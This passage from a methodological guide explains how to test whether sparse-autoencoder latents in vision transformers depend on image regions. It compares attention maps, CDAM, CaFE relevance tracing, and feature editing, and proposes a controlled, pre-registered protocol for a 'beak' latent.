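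| Map | Area with the right class | Fall with the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | 393 | 0 |
| TransMM | 643 | 293 |
| CDAM | 632 | 739 |
| Smooth CDAM | 827 | 823 |

The last column shows the results of a feature swap done with classes instead of features. CDAM's map changes far more with the class than TransMM's does, although the two methods are about equally good when the class is right. Smooth CDAM, which averages 50 maps made with slightly noisy tokens, does best in both columns. But on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, TransMM had the best area. About four fifths of CDAM's lead over the attention map comes from the curve for removing the least important pixels first, so CDAM is mainly better at recognising patches that don't support the class, and only slightly better at finding the ones that do. The evidence for the concept version consists of example pictures.

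Because its backward pass covers only one layer, CDAM takes little compute, but the tokens it scores have already exchanged information with one another. If a token in the sky holds information about the bird, the map for the beak latent will be bright there.

### Tracing the activation back to the image

Han and colleagues go all the way back to the input. They treat one SAE latent's activation as the quantity to explain and estimate how much each patch of the image contributed to it. Their method, CaFE, uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the activation and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer. In its basic form, a unit $i$ that sends $a_iw_{ij}$ to unit $j$ receives a matching share of that unit's relevance:

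$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_iw_{ij}}{\sum_k a_kw_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Suppose the beak latent has an activation of 5.0, and its encoder receives 3.0 from one unit and 1.0 from another. Dividing the 5.0 in the same proportion gives the first unit a relevance of 3.75 and the second 1.25. The division then continues back through the vision transformer until the 5.0 is spread over the image.

The basic rule becomes unstable when inputs nearly cancel. If the two units send 3.0 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1, and the rule gives them relevances of 150 and −145. These still add up to 5.0, but a small change in either input would change them greatly. Practical versions therefore modify the rule. CaFE uses AttnLRP, which adapts the rule to attention layers.

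Han and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE, which learns several nested dictionaries of increasing size, for each layer of CLIP's ViT-L/14, using 500 million patches from ImageNet. They then ran insertion tests, adding patches in the order ranked by either CaFE or the activation map and measuring how quickly the latent's activation recovered. CaFE's order recovered it with fewer patches across the layers, and helped a little even for latents that activate at the same patches that cause their activation.

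They also tried other attribution methods. AttnLRP did best, and integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a blank input and the real one, came close behind. By contrast, AttnLRP had the worst insertion score for class predictions in the Mexican buildings test by Ayyar and colleagues. The best method for tracing a latent may not be the best for tracing a class, so a researcher can't use class results to choose a method for latents.

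Kim and colleagues extended this work in 2026. The method's value is clearest for a latent in layer 22 that they call "Three". It fires most strongly on seemingly arbitrary patches, and the activation map gives little idea of what its images have in common. The traced maps highlight three round objects in one photograph, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. For another latent, whose strongest images show knights, the traced evidence is the armour's metal surface and structure, not the surrounding scene.

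The "Despair" latent also fires in a different place from its evidence. It fires on bare floor because of spilled pills elsewhere. An activation map is misleading for both latents. The "Green Image" latent belongs to the CLS token and has no activation map, so Kim and colleagues relied on tracing to find its evidence.

There is less evidence that the method works for CLS latents than for patch latents. The main experiment compares CaFE with a ranking of patches by activation, which doesn't exist for a latent that fires only on the CLS token. For those latents, the evidence consists of example maps and AttnLRP's general success on other latents.

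The extension also describes its results more cautiously than the 2025 paper. In 2025, CaFE stood for "Causal Feature Explanation", and the paper called its test a validation of causality. In the extension, it stands for "Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation", and Kim and colleagues describe insertion as a proxy for whether the evidence is sufficient. The later wording fits the test better, because an insertion test can show that some patches are enough to activate a latent on an otherwise blank image, but not that the latent needs them in the full photograph.

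The "three" latent also shows why relevance can differ from the effect of removal. If the latent has an activation of 6.0 on an image of three round objects, relevance propagation might assign 2.0 to each object. Covering one object leaves only two, so the activation could fall to zero instead of 4.0. The relevances divide up the activation on this image and don't predict the activation on another image.

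Tracing takes one forward pass per image and one backward pass for each latent mapped on that image. Mapping 100 latents on 100 photographs therefore takes 10,000 backward passes. Activation maps for all of them take only 100 forward passes and a little arithmetic.

### What would show that the region causes the activation?

Each kind of map leaves a different gap between a bright patch and a causal claim:

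| Map | What a bright patch means | What still has to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Activation map | The feature fires on this patch's token | The latent means the same on the CLS token, and the patch's own content drives it |
| Gradient-weighted attention | More attention along routes from this patch would raise the feature | The feature falls when the patch's content is gone, with negative effects included |
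| CDAM | The token entering the last layer supports the feature | The token's information came from the same place in the image |
| CaFE | The propagation rule assigns this patch a share of the activation | The activation really depends on the patch, alone or together with others |

Removing the patch from the input image can close all four gaps, because the whole model then processes the changed image. If covering the beak lowers the CLS latent far more than covering an equal area of river, the activation depends on the beak in that photograph, whichever map suggested it. The activation map needs this check most, since "Elsewhere" latents fire where their cause is absent. CaFE comes closest to showing this dependence on its own, but it still needs the check for latents like "Three" and "Despair", whose evidence has an effect only in combination.

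Feature editing answers the next question, which is whether the activation affects anything the model does. A researcher can remove latent $k$ from a token by subtracting what it adds to the reconstruction:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - z_k\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives examples using DINOv2 and a component that labels each region of an image. Suppressing a latent for paintings removed a framed painting from the predicted labels and left the rest almost unchanged, although the edit changed every patch. Suppressing a latent that seemed to be about cars also removed a van, which confirmed that the latent affects the predicted labels but showed that "car" was too narrow a name for it.

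*SALVE* combines a map with an edit, and the two support different claims. It makes its maps with Grad-FAM, a version of Grad-CAM that targets a latent instead of a class, and it treats the maps of a church and a dog as strong evidence of location. In a ViT, a Grad-CAM map has to come from a point in the network before the final patch tokens. Chefer and colleagues point out that the classifier uses only the CLS token, so the gradients at those patch tokens are all zero.

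*SALVE* then tests the latents by changing the classifier's weights:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\cdot\max(0,\ 1 - \alpha\,|c_j|)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ connects entry $j$ of the CLS vector to class $i$, $c_j$ is how much the latent adds to that entry, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. In the main experiments, which used a ResNet-18, suppressing the "church" latent brought accuracy on churches close to zero with little effect on other classes. The same kind of edit worked on the ViT-B/16. Suppressing a latent for towers hurt the recognition of petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, probably because the model can also use other features to recognize churches.

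These edits are good evidence that the classifier relies on the directions the SAE found. They can't show that the church in the photograph activates the latent, because they change only the weights after the CLS vector, so the latent's activation is the same before and after the edit. In *SALVE*, the claim about location therefore rests on the Grad-FAM pictures. Testing it would require covering the church, running the ViT again and reading the latent's activation from the new CLS vector.

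Editing tokens earlier in the network can help explain a CLS latent's activation. Suppose covering the beak in the photograph lowers the CLS latent from 5.0 to 0.8. The researcher then restores the photograph and removes the beak feature from the two beak tokens in layer 8. If the CLS latent falls to about 1.0, most of the information about the beak still passes through those tokens at layer 8. If it stays near 5.0, the information has probably already spread to other tokens or reached the CLS token. The beak causes the activation in both cases, but in the second, a map of the last layer's attention could show little attention on the beak.

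## How should a visual check be run and reported?

An attention map like the one of the kingfisher depends on the researcher's choice of photograph, layer, head, colour scale and method of enlarging the grid. Any of these choices can make the same latent look well or badly grounded, so a visual check is only worth reporting if the researcher makes them before seeing the results.

### How display choices change the verdict

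In *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification*, Liu, Georgescu and colleagues (2025) average the last layer's CLS attention over the heads to make attention maps of medical scans. This average may be the wrong map for a given latent, but using a fixed method stops the researcher from choosing a different map because it looks better.

A ViT-B/16 has 144 heads to choose from, so it is easy to find a good map by chance. Suppose each head had a 5% chance of putting its brightest patch on the beak by accident. If the heads were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be $1 - 0.95^{144}$, or 99.9%. Real heads are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but a single good map out of 144 is still very weak evidence.

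**Colour scale.** Most plotting code stretches the colours separately for each image. Take one head's map for two photographs, one with the beak in view and one where the bird has tucked it under a wing:

| Photograph | Lowest weight | Highest weight | Brightest patch, own scale | Brightest patch, shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak in view | 0.001 | 0.060 | 100% | 100% |
| Beak hidden | 0.004 | 0.008 | 100% | 12% |

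The head seems to focus sharply in both photographs when each map has its own scale, but on a shared scale the second map is almost uniformly dark. The dark map is accurate, since evenly spread attention would give each patch about 0.005. However, one bright background patch can darken every other map on a shared scale. Capping the scale at a stated value avoids this.

Overlaying the map on the photograph adds another distortion, because the photograph's brightness changes how bright the map looks. In an equal blend, a patch with a map brightness of 0.4 appears at 0.7 over white sky and at 0.3 over dark water. *Seeing Before Colliding* prints the frame, the map and the overlay separately so that readers can compare them.

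Enlarging an attention map with smooth interpolation spreads colour into patches that received little attention. CLIP's ViT-B/32 has a 7 by 7 grid, so each weight covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-pixel image. If two neighbouring cells have brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.2, linear interpolation gives 0.35 at a point 8 pixels inside the darker cell, so a beak tip there would look moderately bright although its own cell is dim. The kingfisher's beak, which covers two patches in a ViT-B/16, would fill only half of one ViT-B/32 cell, and no map from that model could separate the beak from whatever fills the other half. Drawing the cells as plain squares shows how coarse the map is.

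In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker found that gradient-weighted rollout gave scattered maps on blood cell and breast ultrasound images, while Grad-CAM gave focused maps and did better on insertion and deletion. But focused maps don't always score better. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, the same two methods had similar scores even though their maps of scans without lesions looked noticeably different.

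### How easy it is to pick a good example

Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, measured how much maps vary between images and models. They trained ViT-B/16 classifiers on four medical image collections, and medical experts drew a box around the diseased region in 50 images from each. The researchers compared last-layer CLS attention with Grad-CAM and with the gradient-weighted relevance method of Chefer and colleagues.

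They used the pointing game and an overlap score. For the overlap, they kept the brightest 5% of pixels, drew the tightest box around them and compared it with the experts' box. The table gives the results for models that started from ImageNet training with labels or with DINO:

| Images | Starting point | Pointing game, attention | Pointing game, relevance | Overlap, attention | Overlap, relevance |
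|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon polyps | Labels | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Colon polyps | DINO | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Breast tumours | Labels | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Breast tumours | DINO | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Inflamed oesophagus | Labels | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Inflamed oesophagus | DINO | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Bone abnormalities | Labels | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
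| Bone abnormalities | DINO | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Relevance maps had better overlap in every row, while attention maps often did as well or better at the pointing game. A model's accuracy did not predict how well its maps located the target. On the polyp images, a model trained from scratch was 96.0% accurate and its attention hit the polyp in 96% of cases, while a model pretrained on ImageNet labels was 99.7% accurate but its attention hit the polyp in only 36%.

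The breast tumour results depend heavily on the choice of score. DINO's attention peaked inside the experts' box in 26 of 50 images, yet the average overlap was only 0.07. The box rule may be part of the reason. The brightest 5% of pixels amount to about ten patches, so a tumour that covers four patches can score at most about 0.4. One stray bright patch in a far corner can stretch the box over half the image and bring the score close to zero. Chung and colleagues found the experts' boxes inadequate too, because the large ones in the bone and oesophagus images contain healthy tissue and inflate the results.

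If 26 of 50 maps are hits, an author could print four hits or four misses. Four images drawn at random from the 50 would all be hits only about 6% of the time. Chung and colleagues warn against making strong claims from such examples, and when they presented the work in 2024, their first takeaway was how easy it is to cherry-pick good and bad results.

A fixed rule for choosing examples solves much of this problem. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) sorts all the maps by how well they locate the target, divides them into percentile ranges and averages the maps in each range. Averaging requires the target to be in the same place in every image, but a beak's position varies between photographs. A follow-up, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), also shows the middle example from each range, which works for any photographs.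 For the beak latent, a researcher could print the maps at the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of attention on the beak.

### What people learn from looking at maps

User studies give another reason for caution, since people tend to find maps convincing even when the model is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation with 950 people. Participants shown Grad-CAM maps for a bird classifier believed 72.4% of its correct predictions and 67.2% of its wrong ones.

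In a harder task, participants saw unlabeled maps for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet photographs, telling participants the true class slightly lowered their accuracy. Kim, Meister and colleagues suggest that knowing the class may lead people to prefer maps that cover the object well. A rater who knows that a latent is meant to represent "beak" could make the same mistake.

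Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether maps teach people to predict a model. Their 1,150 participants studied images and the model's answers, either with or without maps, and then predicted its answers on new images with no maps shown. In a test where the model relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of its answers after three rounds, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. Some maps also helped with a difficult leaf-sorting task, but none helped with two species of fox that the model often confused.

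Maps that highlighted visually striking areas without using the model gave no benefit for the huskies and wolves (61.4%), so the improvement didn't come simply from having something extra to look at. For the foxes, Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed because the highlighted parts of the two species look alike. A map shows where the evidence is but not which property of it matters, so even a perfect map of the beak latent wouldn't show whether the latent responds to the beak's length or its colour.

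A later review of 68 user studies, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), also found mixed results. Maps sometimes helped people, but often had no effect or made them do worse. They helped more often when the task was about the model than when it was about the image.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the correctness of explanations by showing 200 people line graphs with highlighted segments that overlapped the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted a simulated AI's outputs less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. Because the study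 used graphs to keep people from relying on visual intuition, it's hard to know how large these effects would be for photographs.

### A restrained use of attention maps

*Seeing Before Colliding*, which uses CLIP to warn a simulated racing car of danger, is a good model for presenting untested attention maps. An appendix shows attention rollout for three frames, one from each difficulty level and all from step 50 of the simulation. Using the same step each time leaves less room to cherry-pick frames. As attention moves towards a barrel in the car's path, the danger score rises from 0.619 to 0.634. The paper treats the maps only as a sanity check and describes attention as a noisy proxy for input attribution.

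The caution is justified because CLIP computes the danger score and a separate reward score from the same image vector, so both have the same rollout map. The three frames also differ in more than the barrel, so comparing one frame with and without the barrel would be more informative.

But the paper's main claim doesn't depend on the maps in its appendix. In one set of unseen driving scenarios, the warning system reduced the share of episodes with very high collision costs from 41% to 26%.

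### A protocol for the "beak" latent

Suppose an SAE trained on the CLS vectors of a ViT-B/16 has a latent whose top-activating images all show birds' beaks. A researcher wants to know whether the latent's activation depends on the beak.

Someone who hasn't seen any attention maps outlines the expected region, here the beak, in each photograph. The researcher then writes down what would count as a match, for example that the average attention weight of the beak patches is at least three times that of the bird's other patches.

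**Sample beyond the top images.** A set of 120 photographs could include:

| Photographs | Number | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Visible beak, latent weakly, moderately or strongly active | 20 of each | Whether the result holds across the activation range |
| Bird with its beak hidden | 20 | Whether the latent responds to beaks or to birds in general |
| Visible beak, latent silent | 20 | Whether the map covers beaks even when the latent is silent |
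| No bird, latent active | 20 | Whether something else, such as a thorn, activates the latent |

Photographs in which the latent is silent are an especially useful control because the model produces an attention map whether or not the latent is active. If the map matches the beak in 70% of the active photographs and 68% of the silent ones, the 70% is no evidence about the latent.

The researcher chooses the layer and head on a separate set of photographs, such as 50, by calculating which head contributes most to the latent. Without that calculation, the average over heads in the last layer is a reasonable default. At this stage, the researcher also fixes the colour scale and enlargement and decides how to treat bright background patches.

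**A visual check should compare the attention map with the head's average map and with an unrelated latent.** For example, a head might give each beak patch a weight of 0.030. If its average over all 120 photographs is 0.025 at the same grid positions, most of that weight comes from the beak's position in the picture. If the average is 0.005, the weight probably depends on something in the photograph.

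To compare whole maps, the researcher has to choose a similarity measure. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) rescales each map to sum to one and compares it with records of where people looked. It uses three measures and finds them sensitive to different things: whether the maps cover the same areas, how much their weights differ, and whether their weights rise and fall together. The researcher should choose the measure before comparing the maps, because choosing it afterwards would also allow them to pick the result they want.

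The unrelated latent could be one for rivers that is active on the same photographs. Raw attention and rollout always fail this comparison, so it is informative only for maps that use the latent's direction, such as contribution maps.

Raters should not know which latent they are judging. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) gives a practical design, in which 200 participants saw heat maps of images with at least two objects and had to say which object the model was focusing on, without knowing the text prompt behind the map. They learned the answer only afterwards, and the study included one easy map to catch people who weren't paying attention. Similarly, in *AtomEx* (2026), 30 people had to predict a ViT-B/16's yes-or-no answers from simple scorecards without being told the category.

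For the beak latent, raters could choose between "beak", "eye", "rest of the bird", "background" and "no clear region", which is better than using a detailed rating scale. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE's fine-grained ratings because people differ widely when they have to put a number on a vague idea. Raters should also see maps for the river latent and maps that belong to other photographs. If they choose "beak" for 64% of the beak latent's maps and 61% of the river latent's, they are probably responding to the birds in the photographs rather than to the maps.

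**The last step is the removal test.** The researcher removes the beak from the input image and measures the feature's activation, using the removal of an equal area of wing or river as the control. The researcher should decide in advance how large a fall counts, such as more than half of the activation. If the activation falls that far in 51 of the 60 photographs where the feature is active and the beak is visible, the rate is 85%, plus or minus about nine percentage points.

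### What each outcome allows

| Map | Activation after covering the beak | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| On the beak | Falls, but not when the control area is covered | The latent depends on the beak in these photographs, and the map pointed to the right place |
| On the beak | Unchanged | The latent doesn't need the beak here. It may use another region, or the beak may be one of several sufficient cues |
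| Elsewhere | Falls, but not when the control area is covered | The latent depends on the beak, and the map missed it |
| Elsewhere | Unchanged | Neither result supports the label. The highlighted region is worth covering next |
| Either | Falls just as much when the control area is covered | The alteration itself may be responsible, so the test needs a different fill |

The first row doesn't show that the map is specific to the latent. If the map looks the same for the river latent, or on photographs where the original latent is inactive, the beak stands out for some other reason. The third row is the case where a researcher who saw only the map would reject a correct label.

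The hidden-beak photographs can be used to narrow or widen the label. If the latent's activation stays near 5.0 when the beak is tucked away, "beak" is too narrow, even if covering a visible beak lowers it. The latent might respond to several parts of a bird's head, for example. If it is also strongly active on thorns, "thin pointed shape" might be a better name.

### What to state in a report

A reader needs the following details to judge or repeat the check:

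- the model, its patch size and whether it has registers, with the share of attention they receive
- the token on which the researcher trained the SAE or probe, and the latent's range of activations
- the method, layer and head, and how the researcher chose them
- the lowest and highest raw weights, the colour scale and the type of interpolation
- how many photographs the check used, how the researcher sampled them and which rule selected the printed ones
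- the expected region and the criterion for a match, with the date of writing
- the results for the average map, the unrelated latent and the silent photographs
- the number of raters, what they knew and how often they agreed
- the method of removal, and the activations before and after it for both the beak and the control area
- the photographs in which the prediction failed

A researcher who has made only the maps can state that limit in the caption: "The maps show last-layer CLS attention, averaged over heads, for five photographs chosen at fixed percentiles. They are not specific to the beak latent, and we did not test whether the latent's activation depends on the highlighted regions."
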